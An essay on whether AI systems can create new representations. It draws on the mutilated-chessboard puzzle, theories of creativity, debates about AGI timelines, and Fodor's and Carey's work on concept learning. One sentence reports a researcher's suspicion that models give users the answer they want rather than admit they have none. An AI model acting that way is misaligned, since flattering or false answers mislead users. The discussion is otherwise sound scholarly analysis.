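# Can AI systems devise new representations and techniques? The problem of representation change and the Gödelian arguments about self-modifying systems

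## What is a representation, and what counts as a new one?

In the study of problem solving, a representation is the set of objects, variables, moves and tests that a solver uses to state a problem and look for an answer. The choice of representation can matter more than the effort put into solving the problem. For example, the psychologists Hélie and Pizlo point out in *When is psychology research useful in artificial intelligence?* that multiplication is tedious in Roman numerals and easy in Arabic numerals, although both notations name the same numbers.

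People still supply most of the representations that artificial intelligence (AI) systems work in. Cao and Yang (2026) observe in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that the usual tests of these systems specify a representation in advance, such as a programming language and a set of tests, a formal language and a proof checker, or a fixed form for the answer. Some researchers hold that making new representations is the central part of general intelligence and that current methods cannot do it. Others argue that a machine cannot step outside its own framework, or cannot certify that a change to itself is an improvement. They base this on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough to express arithmetic leaves some true statements of arithmetic unproved. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check, and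 it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Both arguments depend on what counts as a new representation, and most of the vocabulary for discussing that question comes from a puzzle about dominoes.

### The mutilated chessboard

Removing two diagonally opposite corners from a 64-square chessboard leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two squares that share a side. Can 31 dominoes cover the 62 squares?

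Most people start by laying down one domino after another, going back a few steps when some square has no free neighbour. Hélie and Pizlo describe this in terms that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon introduced in 1972. The states are the possible arrangements of dominoes on the board, and the operators, which lead from one state to another, are laying a domino on two free neighbouring squares and picking one up. The search begins at the empty board and aims at the full one. The problem space is the set of all states that these moves can reach from the start. It is finite, so an exhaustive search would settle whether a covering exists, but a person who has failed a hundred times knows hardly more about this than at the beginning.

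The colours of the squares show that 31 dominoes cannot cover the board. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino must cover one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each.

The solver now represents each state by two numbers, the counts of uncovered squares of each colour, instead of by an arrangement of dominoes. The empty board is (32, 30). Each new domino reduces both numbers by one, so their difference stays at 2. A full board would be (0, 0), which no sequence of moves can reach because its difference is 0. The new representation has only 31 states, from (32, 30) down to (2, 0), in place of an enormous number of arrangements.

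The colours add no new information, since a square's colour is given by the remainder when the sum of its row and column numbers is divided by 2. The mathematician Luca Fanelli (2026), in *The Next Fourier Transform*, distinguishes two ways a representation can obstruct a solver: it may lose distinctions that the task needs, or it may keep all the information but organise it so poorly that the useful structure is hidden. The uncoloured board has the second problem. The pair of colour counts loses a great deal of information, because it does not record where any domino lies. That loss is harmless for this puzzle but matters for others. Suppose we start again with the full board and remove the two neighbours of one corner, which share a colour, and two squares of the corner's own colour from elsewhere. Thirty squares of each colour remain, so the counts do not rule out a covering, but none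 exists because no domino can cover the isolated corner.

Psychologists call a puzzle of this sort an insight problem: it is hard until the solver represents it differently, and then it becomes easy. Hélie and Pizlo give a shorter example. Water lilies on a lake double in area every day and cover it completely on day 60. On which day do they cover half? People who try to write an equation for the growth often fail, but going back one day from the full lake gives the answer, day 59. In *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, the data scientist Roitblat contrasts insight problems with path problems, in which the solver is given a starting state, a goal and a set of operators. He writes that insight problems provide none of these. That is too strong for the chessboard puzzle, whose statement contains all three, although they are the wrong ones to work with and the solver can't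 tell this from the statement.

### McCarthy's definition of a creative solution

In *Creative Solutions to Problems*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1999) used the chessboard to define creativity without reference to the solver's mind. He proposed that a solution is creative if it involves concepts that appear neither in the statement of the problem nor in the general knowledge surrounding it. The colouring proof qualifies because the problem statement concerns squares and dominoes, not colour.

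McCarthy's lectures on the puzzle set off an informal competition for the least creative proof. Shmuel Winograd of IBM offered one that doesn't use colours. The top row has seven squares left. Dominoes lying within that row cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of the second row's eight squares to cover, so an odd number of dominoes must extend into the third row, and so on down the board. An odd number of dominoes therefore cross each of the seven boundaries between rows, which makes the total number of vertical dominoes odd. The same argument applied to columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is also odd. The total number of dominoes would then be even, but covering the board takes 31.

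McCarthy still judged this proof creative, and by his own definition he was right, because the number of dominoes crossing from one row to the next, and whether it is odd or even, appears nowhere in the puzzle. More than one new concept can lead to a solution of the same problem. The proofs he called "genuinely non-creative" came from programs that Mark Stickel and Dan Pehoushek wrote separately. The programs used 256 yes-or-no variables, four per square for the four directions in which a domino might project from it, and a general procedure for showing that no assignment of values satisfies all the constraints. Stickel's program took 5.3 seconds on a 1990s Pentium. So whether the puzzle requires insight depends on the solver, at least on a board of this size, since mechanical proofs of this kind get rapidly longer as the board grows.

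McCarthy wrote the colouring proof in set theory and identified the creative steps in it. One is the definition of colour as a remainder, which he called creative but said "doesn't give the solution by itself". A solver who has this definition must still find the key step, the claim that any set of non-overlapping dominoes covers equal numbers of squares of each colour.

The definition's weakness is its phrase about general knowledge. Everybody knows that chessboards have two colours, so the concept was arguably present from the start. McCarthy answers that readers at first treat the two colours as irrelevant, and that an 8 × 8 array would make a purer version of the puzzle. The definition also concerns only the solution, so it doesn't distinguish a proof that somebody discovered from the same proof copied out of a book. That suits McCarthy's purpose, but a claim about what a program can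 devise must also consider how the program got the solution.

### Searching, recombining, adding and changing

People who argue about machine creativity often conflate four activities that are distinct in the chessboard example. In the table, a primitive is a basic unit of a representation that a solver can use without spelling out its definition.

| Activity | What stays fixed | On the chessboard |
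|---|---|---|
| Searching a space | States, moves and test | Trying one placement after another |
| Recombining primitives | The stock of primitives | Joining single placements into a routine, such as filling each row from the left |
| Adding a primitive | The older vocabulary, which the new term extends | Defining the colour of a square |
| Changing the space or its test of success | Perhaps only the question that prompted the work | Replacing arrangements by pairs of numbers; accepting a proof of impossibility where one had hoped for a covering |

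Searching and recombining usually go together. For example, a program that writes programs combines existing instructions and searches among the combinations. Adding a primitive to a language need not enlarge what the language can express, because anyone can replace a word such as "colour" with its definition, but it changes what a solver can reach in limited time.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, drew the best-known line through this territory. Exploratory creativity, in her account, moves through a "conceptual space" whose rules stay as they are. Transformational creativity alters or drops one of the rules that define the space, and ideas become possible that could not have arisen before. Her standard example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. As long as chemists took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms, benzene could not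 be a ring; Kekulé allowed closed strings, and aromatic chemistry became available for others to explore. (She has a further category, combinational creativity, for unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, as in much poetic imagery.)

Boden concedes that no clear line separates exploration from transformation, because even a trivial rule change permits something new. Wiggins (2006) had raised this difficulty more formally in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*. He splits the rules into three sets: those that define which items belong to the space, those a particular creator uses to move through it, and those used to judge the value of what the creator finds. A creator's technique may never lead to some items in the space, and finding one of them can be a greater feat than changing a rule to admit a single extra item. Wiggins also shows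 that changing the rules is itself a search through a space of rule sets.

Boden replies that the distinction survives because exploration changes none of the initial rules, while transformation changes some. Both sides can be right because they are describing different levels. A program that tries out thousands of candidate definitions is searching a space of definitions, and whenever it adopts one, it also changes the space in which it looks for proofs. The complaint that a machine "only searches" therefore has little meaning unless the critic specifies which space it is searching.

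The test of success can also change without anyone mentioning it. Hélie and Pizlo discuss a sliding puzzle with 15 numbered tiles. Richard Korf's search algorithm examined 6,009,130,748 states to find the shortest solution from one starting position, which was 65 moves long. Pizlo solved the same position by hand in 121 moves and about two minutes. People typically attend to one tile at a time and treat the rest as interchangeable, and Hélie and Pizlo attribute the reduction in search to this simpler representation. But Korf's program had to guarantee the shortest solution, while Pizlo only had to find one, so some of the reduction comes from an easier test, and the comparison does not show how much.

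Kekulé's proposal of the benzene ring changed the space of possible structures but not the test for judging them. As Wiggins notes, chemists judged the ring by the standard they already had, which was whether the theory explained the data. Cao and Yang are more interested in concepts such as entropy, whose worth, they argue, showed only in theories and experiments that the concept itself made possible. No evaluator built on the older vocabulary could have measured the full value of such concepts in advance.

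### New to whom?

Fanelli's vocabulary handles the matter of novelty better than McCarthy's or Boden's. He separates three levels:

- Representation learning is the construction or adjustment of an encoding that improves performance on some task. Neural networks do this in training, and Fanelli warns against contrasting humans who invent representations with machines that merely handle fixed ones.
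- Representation invention is the production of a system of variables or relations that its maker can put in front of others and that the relevant body of mathematics did not already contain.
- Representational revolution occurs when a representation reorganises, broadly and lastingly, which problems can lend methods to which others.

Fanelli makes "broadly and lastingly" precise using a transfer cost, the difficulty of carrying an effective way of thinking from problem P to problem Q. An innovation counts as a revolution on a family of problems, fixed in advance, if it meets two conditions. It must shift the transfer cost by at least a chosen amount for pairs involving at least a chosen share of the problems, and shifts of that size must persist in a sufficiently broad core of the family after mathematicians have absorbed the innovation. Fanelli admits that nobody has a scale for transfer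 costs, so the definition helps state claims clearly but does not provide a measurement. It allows a revolution without an invention. For example, Daniel Bernoulli had already proposed pure vibrations as the building blocks of a string's motion before Joseph Fourier, whose work led to a common language for heat, waves and general functions.

Novelty comes in four grades. A representation may be new to the prompt, to the current interaction with the system, to the target domain or family of problems, or to mathematics. Fanelli holds that only the last supports an unqualified claim of invention. Suppose a program receives the domino puzzle on a plain 8 × 8 array and proposes colouring the squares with two colours. The colouring is new to the prompt and, if nobody has mentioned it, to the interaction, but it is not new to tiling puzzles or to mathematics. The solution may still be creative by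 McCarthy's definition, but the program has invented nothing by Fanelli's. Applying a known representation in a field that has never used it is an intermediate case, and Fanelli grants that the effects can be large.

### When a new primitive pays for itself

If any new label counts as a new representation, novelty is easy to achieve. Cao and Yang therefore propose two conditions under which a new primitive is "generative", their word for one worth adding. They define these conditions for a family F of tasks and a search budget B. L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to task f that a search can find within the budget, or infinity if the search finds none. L′(f) is the same quantity once the language contains the new primitive π, and L(π) is the length of π's definition in the old language.

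Amortised compression requires that the definition repay its cost over the family:

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), summing over all f in F.

Feasibility extension requires that some tasks in F move from out of reach to within reach: L(f) is infinite and L′(f) is finite.

Taken literally, the conditions interfere with each other. If even one task was out of reach before, the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite. The inequality then holds if π brings every task within the budget, however clumsy π is, and fails if any task stays out of reach, so it no longer tests for compression. The sensible fix is to use the lengths of the shortest solutions that exist in the inequality, regardless of budget, and to apply the budget only in the feasibility condition.

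A toy example illustrates both. Ten tasks each have a 20-symbol solution written in a two-symbol alphabet, and all ten solutions contain the same 12-symbol fragment. If we give the fragment a one-symbol name, the definition takes 13 symbols, 12 for the fragment and one for the name. Each solution then shrinks to 9 symbols, the name plus the 8 symbols outside the fragment.

| | Without the name | With the name |
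|---|---|---|
| One task | 20 | 13 + 9 = 22 |
| Ten tasks | 200 | 13 + 90 = 103 |

For a single task, the name makes the description longer. From two tasks on, it saves symbols (31 against 40 for two tasks), though counting symbols slightly overstates the saving, because a symbol drawn from three carries more bits than one drawn from two. In bits, the 103 symbols come to about 163 against the original 200, and the name first shortens the description at four tasks. The colouring of the chessboard can also be reused. It works for every board with unequal numbers of the two colours, whereas Marvin Minsky's entry in the competition, a count of dominoes from diagonal to diagonal, was specific to the 8 × 8 board.

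Suppose the search can try at most 100,000 candidates per task. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 symbols over two letters, so a blind search cannot try them all. The name adds a third letter but shortens the solution to 9 symbols, and there are 3^9, or 19,683, strings of that length. Even if the search tries every shorter string first, it will find the solution within 29,523 candidates.

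Neither condition accounts for the search needed to find the fragment, which in the toy case takes most of the trials. Suppose the solver knows only that some 12-symbol fragment would help. Testing each of the 4,096 possible fragments by searching through 19,683 candidates on one task takes about 81 million trials, nearly eight times as many as solving all ten tasks by brute force without naming a fragment. It is better to solve two tasks by brute force, in about 2.1 million trials, and compare the solutions to find the common part. The other eight tasks then need fewer than 160,000 trials in total. But somebody has to relax the search budget for the first two. Cao and Yang's conditions can be used to judge whether a primitive is worth having once it has been found, but the dispute about machines is largely over how it is found.

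### Systems that change their own representation

So far, someone outside the representation has changed it. To make such a change alone, a system must describe its own rules, propose altered versions and judge whether they are better. Wiggins draws this consequence from his framework when he writes that the creator must be "in some sense aware of the rules" it applies. He puts accidental changes in a separate category, which he calls serendipity. Judging is the harder part, because the system's standards are among the rules it may revise, and it must rely on them while judging whether it can rely on their replacements. This self-reference connects representation change to mathematical logic, because Gödel's theorems concern statements in a formal system about that system's own proofs.

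## Why do some researchers hold that creating representations is the core of general intelligence?

A system that changed its own representation would take over work that people now do for it. In his book *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (2020), Roitblat argues that a machine must be able to do this work to count as generally intelligent, and that nobody yet knows how to build one that can. He doesn't think machines are incapable of it in principle. In TechTalks' *Why AI can’t solve unknown problems*, a review of the book that draws on an exchange with him, he blames AI's flaws on the people who build it rather than on computation itself, and he expects those flaws to lessen. His claim is about existing methods, so facts about those methods can refute it.

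### Roitblat's argument

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, gives a fuller version, which comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A generally intelligent system must handle the full range of problems that people handle.
2. Many of these problems arrive without a defined space of states, a set of moves or a goal.
3. In every present system people supply the representation and the evaluation, and the machine only adjusts parameters, the numbers inside a model that training changes.
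4. Nobody knows a method by which a machine could generate representations.
5. So present systems lack an essential part of general intelligence.

The first premise goes back to Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who predicted in 1958 that machines would come to handle every sort of problem to which people had applied their minds. Roitblat takes this as the definition of the goal. For the second premise, he uses Simon's later distinction between well-structured problems, such as chess, and ill-structured ones, such as climate change. The task in climate change could be to remove carbon from the atmosphere or to emit less of it, and Venice could raise the city or put barriers at the mouth of its lagoon. Each formulation leads to different moves and a different test of success, and the original problem doesn't determine which one to use. Roitblat makes the same point with physics. Anyone who passed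 school algebra can solve E = mc², but the hard part was treating mass and energy as equivalent, which Einstein had to do first.

The third premise rests on a formula that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published in 2012:

Learning = Representation + Evaluation + Optimisation

The representation determines what a system could learn, the evaluation scores possible solutions, and the optimisation searches for one that scores well. Roitblat says that people supply the first two. He calls their contribution "anthropogenic debt", because a machine would have to replace it with its own representations and evaluations before it could be general or autonomous. Chess programs, for example, owe their success to whoever first thought of choosing a move as choosing a branch in a tree of possible continuations.

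It is easy to overlook how much an AI system's success can depend on the representations its designer supplies. In a Bongard problem, the solver sees six line drawings on the left and six on the right, and must name a feature that every drawing in one set has and every drawing in the other lacks. In 2018, a developer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do well on these problems after first training it on a million images composed from 24 basic drawing units. The network didn't have to name the feature, only to choose which of two further images fitted the left-hand set. Roitblat concludes that most of the intelligence in the system was Kharagorgiev's.

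For the generative models behind today's chatbots, he lists seventeen human contributions, grouped here by the part of the work they belong to.

| Part of the work | What people contribute |
|---|---|
| Design of the network | Number of layers; types of layers; connection patterns; activation functions; number of attention heads; context size |
| Data | Training data; the representation of words as tokens and vectors |
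| Training | Training task; regimen for each layer; optimisation method; measures of progress |
| Feedback | Human ratings for reinforcement learning; rules for changing parameters in response to them |
| Use | Selection of problems; prompt; temperature and other settings |

He contrasts these with one contribution by the machine, which adjusts its parameters through gradient descent, repeatedly nudging each one in the direction that reduces the error.

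One entry in Roitblat's list is partly wrong, because people choose the length of the word vectors but training sets the numbers in them. A more serious problem is that the list describes how people build and launch a model but not what the trained model does. When a language model answers a question, it normally changes no parameters but carries out a long computation, which the list omits. By the same accounting, natural selection contributes only changes in gene frequencies, but it does not follow that people think by changing gene frequencies.

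Roitblat also claims that trained models paraphrase patterns in their training text and fail where no such pattern exists. If that is true, his conclusion follows, even though his list cannot establish it.

### Benson-Tilsen on what a concept does

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT (2023), defends a similar conclusion on different grounds. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He writes that language models have "fixed, partial concepts with fixed, partial understanding". A model can combine its concepts in new ways and draw new deductions from them, as people can. But he argues that the concepts don't grow or change to fit a new context, so beyond some point, well short of what people can manage, a trained model will not recognise or use a new analogy. In his view, more training adds more partial concepts,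 but mostly those already present in the data, and it takes far more examples than a person would need.

*Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023) distinguishes four ways in which new understanding can relate to the mind that acquires it. Suppose the mind were a language. A new word would be "endosystemic" novelty, because it relates to the other words as they relate to each other. A grammatical innovation would be "diasystemic", because it alters many elements at once. A technical jargon, tightly knit in itself but only loosely tied to the rest of the language, would be "parasystemic", and an encounter with a foreign language would be "ectosystemic". Most new ideas, according to the paper, resemble the new word. The paper also offers the guess that AI systems would arrive at system-wide changes by accumulating small additions of their own rather than by reading about them. On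 this view, adding primitives and changing a space, which Boden's distinction tends to separate, can be stages of one process.

In a dialogue with the AI researcher Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen also distinguished ideas that are new to the world from ideas that people have "originarily", meaning that the ideas arise in them and are not copied. All ideas new to the world are originary, but so are some that others have had before. For example, he says children learn to think of chairs largely on their own and only then attach the word. He denies that language models or image generators do the same, and regards this ability as the one to look for when asking whether AGI is near.

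Demski doubts that the gap is fundamental. He points to the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train language models on roughly as much text as a person learns from. With some design changes and repeated passes over the data, they have matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, but the result shows that models need so much data partly because of how developers have chosen to train them. In the comments on Demski's post, Benson-Tilsen explains that the data requirement itself isn't his main concern. He sees it as a sign that researchers have not yet found the algorithms that let people both learn from little data and think of new things.

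### How much success proves

When a person writes certain sentences about category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, a reader can infer that the person will probably recognise the same mathematical structure in an unfamiliar setting and have some sense of what changes if one of its properties is dropped. Benson-Tilsen calls this inference "broken" for language models, because developers have optimised them for tasks that are short, easy to score and plentiful in the data. He adds that observers concluded that the models were surprisingly general, but should also have concluded that the tasks needed less generality than anyone had thought. He notes that a search engine can display a fine poem after a few keystrokes.

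Roitblat argues that inferring general intelligence from a passed test commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because a system with general intelligence would pass, but so might a system without it. This is correct about deduction, but a pass can still be evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model forms its own concepts. On a familiar test, such a model would pass with probability 0.9, and a model that only reuses its training text would pass with probability 0.6. A pass then raises the 10% to about 14%. On a test where the training text contains nothing to reuse, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.01, and a pass would raise the 10% to about 85%. Roitblat and Benson-Tilsen therefore have good reason to discount success on known tasks, but that reason weakens as the tasks become less familiar. Roitblat's rule would also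 count against his own view that models succeed by paraphrasing, since success couldn't reveal that method either.

Some researchers decide whether AI systems are creative by how they define creativity. *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, by Franceschelli and Musolesi, separates a functionalist perspective, which looks at the observable features of what a system produces, from an ontological one, which looks at the underlying process and its social and personal sides. The paper argues that agents built on language models are creative in the functionalist sense. Roitblat could accept this conclusion and keep his argument, which is about process.

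When a commenter asked Benson-Tilsen whether a useful new definition from a language model would surprise him, he said that it depended. A short script could pair up properties from a list and, for each pair, define a kind of topological space in which every subset with the first property also has the second. He guessed that some of these definitions would be both new and useful. He would have been impressed if a model had been the first to find one of the standard notions of curvature. To test a model on an unfamiliar concept, he proposed removing everything about angular momentum from the training data, leaving in momentum and rotation, and seeing whether the trained model can pick up the missing concept from a few examples.

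Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, later replied that he would expect a near-future model to manage this. Given several suitable problems, it would notice that the cross product of position and momentum, which is angular momentum, kept turning up. Benson-Tilsen conceded that he would not be very surprised if a model did this, and he withdrew the test as underspecified. Scientists had studied angular momentum in detail before anyone developed the cross product explicitly, so it is unclear how much the experimenter should delete. He now says that concepts are "big and smeared out" over their history.

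The difficulty is real, but the retreat weakens his position, because a view about what machines cannot do needs some observation that would count against it. He has named other observations that would: many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, insightful science done without help, or performance equal to that of current models from 300 times less training data. He also roughly accepted another commenter's reading of his view, that within three years no language model would produce a new concept that gained substantial adoption in any field. Those three years ended in 2026, so mathematical results from that year bear directly on the forecast.

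### Do networks form representations of their own?

The third premise seems to conflict with the fact that training gives neural networks internal encodings nobody specified. Roitblat anticipated this objection in his book. In a passage that TechTalks quotes, he rejects the claim that deep networks learn their own representations, because "the structure of the network determines what representations it can derive from its inputs."

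Saying that a network's structure "determines" its encodings can mean that the structure limits which encodings the network can form, or that it selects the ones the network does form. The structure does limit them, but the data and training must do much of the selecting, because the transformer, the design behind most language models, is also used for images and protein sequences and forms different encodings in each case.

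Brains are also limited by a fixed structure. They respond to only some wavelengths of light, and most adults can repeat back only about seven digits. Roitblat describes a man, SF, who learned to repeat 81 digits by grouping them into running times and dates. SF changed how he encoded the digits, within the limits his brain imposed. If a fixed structure prevents networks from creating their own representations, it prevents people from doing so too, so Roitblat needs some other difference between people and networks.

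In the comments on his post, Benson-Tilsen guesses that language models already compress what they read in interesting ways that differ from people's, and that researchers might extract new concepts by studying a model's internals. He expects that those concepts took far more data to learn than human ones and are "weirdly flat", unfit for many of the ways people use concepts. If so, the difference would lie in what a learner can do with an encoding once it has one. SF deliberately revised his encoding while practising. A trained model keeps its parameters fixed while it works on a problem, although it can define a new term in its working text and then use it. Experiments are needed to determine how far this can substitute for changing the parameters.

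In Fanelli's terms, networks plainly do representation learning, and the dispute is over whether they can do representation invention. One experiment that Demski cites falls near the boundary between the two. Researchers trained a language model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write out the function's code. Nobody had given it that code, but it had already learned the programming language.

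### When agents do the designing

Roitblat drew up his list in early 2025, and some entries are out of date because AI developers now give part of the listed work to agents, which are language models that can run code and act on the results. Design settings are the easiest to hand over, and automated searches over them are older than the list. In 2017 a team at Google had a program build activation functions from elementary operations. The best one it found, which the team called Swish, matched a function that others had proposed shortly before. Human ratings are no longer needed where a program can grade the answers. Demski describes a process in which a model produces many chains of reasoning, and developers keep the ones that did well on tasks with checkable answers and train the model to reason like that in general. Models also write prompts and training data for other models.

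Domingos's second term, evaluation, is harder to hand over to agents. An agent needs a score to compare two network designs, and a person usually chooses that score. People also usually choose the training task and decide which problems are worth solving. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists as a common mistake the assumption that AI research is just hill-climbing, which means repeatedly taking whatever small step improves a known score. If Ord is right, agents could take over most of Roitblat's seventeen entries without doing the part of the work Roitblat cares about.

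An agent could also propose scores, but it would need some way to judge them, and that too would have come from somewhere. The same is true of people, whose hunger, pain and curiosity come from evolution, and of scientists, whose sense of a good problem comes largely from teachers. Everyone relies on some goals and standards they didn't create, so general intelligence can't require doing without them. A more reasonable requirement is that a system should be able to find a useful representation for a problem when it has none. A system might meet this requirement regardless of who designed its layers.

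The fourth premise, that nobody knows a method for generating representations, has a similar gap. Roitblat also writes that little is known about how people solve insight problems, yet people solve them. A system can therefore have an ability for which no one can write down the method, and training regularly gives networks abilities that their designers could not have programmed by hand. The premise shows that nobody can deliberately design the ability into a system. To conclude that present systems lack it, Roitblat has to show that they fail at problems that require it.

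### The recombination reply

Some of Benson-Tilsen's readers reject the idea that new concepts are central to intelligence. Raemon, a commenter, argued that creativity is mostly combining concepts. In his view, very intelligent people think faster, hold more complexity in mind at once, and have better building blocks, including some for making new blocks. They also search more efficiently for the block they need. He thinks current models have most of a moderately smart person's tools for generating ideas, but need to get better at noticing when they are doing a poor imitation of a task and at persisting through long plans. According to another reply, powerful new concepts are rare among people too and spread slowly, so a machine that skillfully used the concepts already recorded could go very far without adding any.

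Demski uses the term "deductive closure of human knowledge" for everything that follows from some combination of what people already know, and no person has come near exhausting it. He admits that the models he had tried fell short of it too. They explained category theory well but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly unusual way, and when they attempted new theorems, they tended to assume what they had to prove. He suspects that developers have trained them to give the answer a user wants rather than admit that they don't have one.

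Benson-Tilsen replies to Raemon that differences between people reveal little about what intelligence consists of. He thinks nearly all children have nearly all of the elements of intelligence, and that adults overlook how much children do to construct their worlds. He also denies that current models have the tools Raemon attributes to them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. When someone names and reuses a combination of concepts, it becomes a new building block, so a mind can make new concepts by combining old ones. Raemon half expects this answer, and asks whether Benson-Tilsen would say that the important part is searching efficiently for useful blocks, and that nobody has a working version of that search. The two sides still disagree about how good current models already are at it. Measuring what the models produce could settle this, but reasoning about the nature of creativity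 will not.

### Would most people pass?

If general intelligence required creating new representations on demand, a large share of people would lack it. Roitblat's grandest examples are the equivalence of mass and energy, the game tree in chess, and backpropagation, the procedure that made it practical to train networks of many layers. These are the work of a few people, and almost nobody else has done anything comparable. Many people struggle with much smaller changes of representation. In one of Roitblat's puzzles, a drawer holds five black socks for every four brown ones, and you have to work out how many to take out to be certain of a matching pair. Many educated people start calculating from the ratio, which is irrelevant, because with two colours any three socks include a pair.

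Roitblat grants that it may be too much to expect a machine to deal with climate change, but answers that ordinary people face ill-structured problems of smaller scope every day. For example, someone deciding whether a quarrel at work is about money or respect is choosing a representation. Benson-Tilsen's criterion is even easier for people to meet, because an originary idea needn't be new to anyone else. Every child who works out what a chair is has met the criterion.

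If a concept only has to be new to the solver, the argument is no longer absurd, but the claim about machines is harder to check. Experts can recognise the rare concept that is new to mathematics. Concepts that are new only to the solver are common, and when a child forms one, we can be fairly sure that nobody supplied it. We usually can't be sure of that with a model trained on most of what people have written, and the angular momentum experiment was an attempt to avoid this problem.

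## Can a learner acquire a concept it could not already express?

A child who works out what a chair is seems to gain a concept she lacked before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning can't produce new concepts, in children or in anything else. If he was right, a machine that learns can only rearrange the concepts it started with.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor held that people think in an inner language, and in *The Language of Thought* (1975) he asked how anyone could learn a new concept in such a language. *Fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on a linguistics blog, retells one of his examples. An experimenter shows you cards, some of which are "miv", and gives you a cookie whenever you pick out a miv card. According to the usual theories of learning, you guess a rule of the form "a card is miv if and only if it is F", check it against the rewards, and keep it or try another. Suppose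 the miv cards are the red squares. You can't test the right rule unless you can already think "red and square", so the experiment teaches you what the word "miv" applies to but doesn't let you think anything you couldn't think before.

The psychologist Susan Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, sets out the argument as the philosopher Georges Rey reconstructs it. It has three premises:

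- **Confirmation:** all learning consists of confirming hypotheses.
- **Construction:** a learner can only build hypotheses by logically combining concepts she already has.
- **Atomism:** the concepts behind most simple words, such as "dog", are not combinations of other concepts.

By Fodor's argument, nobody can learn the concept of a dog, because any hypothesis that captured it would have to contain it. Carey says the *Oxford English Dictionary* has over 500,000 such simple words, and Fodor came to believe that practically all the concepts they express are innate. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick generalize his conclusion, saying that people know at least one language without learning it and that this language is as powerful as any they can learn.

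The 1975 book allowed that a concept might be neither learned nor innate. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) points out that Fodor thought a person might acquire a concept without learning it, for instance when the limits on her thinking change as she grows up. He then used the argument against the psychologist Jean Piaget in a debate with Piaget and Noam Chomsky, published in 1980. According to *Fodor and the innateness of all (Basic) concepts*, he objected that Piaget described how children test and revise hypotheses but not where they get the concepts in them.

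Margolis and Laurence (2011) explain in *Learning Matters* that Fodor went further in *LOT 2* (2008), dropping Atomism as unnecessary and claiming that nobody can learn even a compound concept such as "green or triangular". He also gave up the claim that concepts are innate and attributed them to biological processes that involve no reasoning.

### Learning without testing hypotheses

Margolis and Laurence reply with the example of a dancer who is trying to memorise a Scottish country dance by watching it. She corrects her list of steps several times, until she notices the one step she had missed. She puts together the complete sequence only then, when she already has all the evidence she needs. She has tested hypotheses without using the final concept in any of them, so the process isn't circular. Margolis and Laurence also argue that learning doesn't always involve a test. Someone who sees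 a black swan for the first time simply forms the concept of a black swan.

These examples refute the 2008 claim but not the 1975 argument. The dancer already had a concept of each step, and the birdwatcher had the concepts "black" and "swan". Neither can now express anything that she couldn't have expressed by combining the concepts she already had.

Carey therefore looks for cases in which a learner gains a primitive. Indigo buntings migrate by the stars, but the star that marks north changes over thousands of years, so evolution could not have given them a fixed picture of it. Nestlings watch the night sky turn and store the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation. When experimenters made a planetarium sky turn around a different point, the birds later steered by that point. A bunting doesn't compare candidates for north or define north in terms of other concepts. Carey thinks people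 do something similar when they meet their first kangaroo, forming a concept that means roughly "the same kind of animal as that one" and has no definition. She accepts Atomism but rejects Confirmation and Construction.

A defender of Fodor can answer that the bunting was born with a place for north in its navigation system, and that people were born with the idea of a kind of animal. But "the same kind as that one" refers to nothing until the learner has met an animal, so the encounter adds something that recombining earlier concepts could not. The addition is limited, because the new concept fills a role the learner already had. Carey calls this the easy route to new primitives. The concepts that matter most for science, such as entropy, had no existing role to fill.

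### How children learn what "seven" means

Carey (2004) had already proposed a harder route, which she calls bootstrapping, and her main example was the positive integers. In her account, young children start with three resources related to number, none of which can represent exactly seven. They have a sense of approximate quantity, which can't distinguish 10 things from 11. They can keep track of up to about three individual objects, but without a symbol for how many there are. They also pick up grammatical markers such as "a" and "some".

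Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite the number words while pointing at objects one by one, but the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d". Over the next year and a half, they learn what "one" means, then "two", "three" and sometimes "four". At about three and a half, they suddenly understand how counting gives the size of a set, for all the number words they can recite.

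In Carey's account of the jump, the memorised list is at first a set of placeholders whose only meaning is their order. At some point the child notices that when she counts three things, she stops at the word she already uses for three things. So she matches the order of the words with the order of the sets and infers that moving one word along the list means adding one object. "Seven" then gets its meaning partly from its place in the list, and Carey regards it as a new primitive.

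A parrot named Alex provides unusual evidence for this kind of inference. He had learned "one" to "six" as sizes of sets and as names of the written numerals. Irene Pepperberg then taught him the names of the numerals 7 and 8, and that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8, but she never paired the new names with sets. When first asked how many treats were in a set of seven, he answered correctly. He later got 11 of 12 questions right when asked to find the set that matched a number. His training was also consistent with "seven" meaning any number above six. Alex was one bird with decades of training, but he inferred the quantities from the order of the numerals without feedback.

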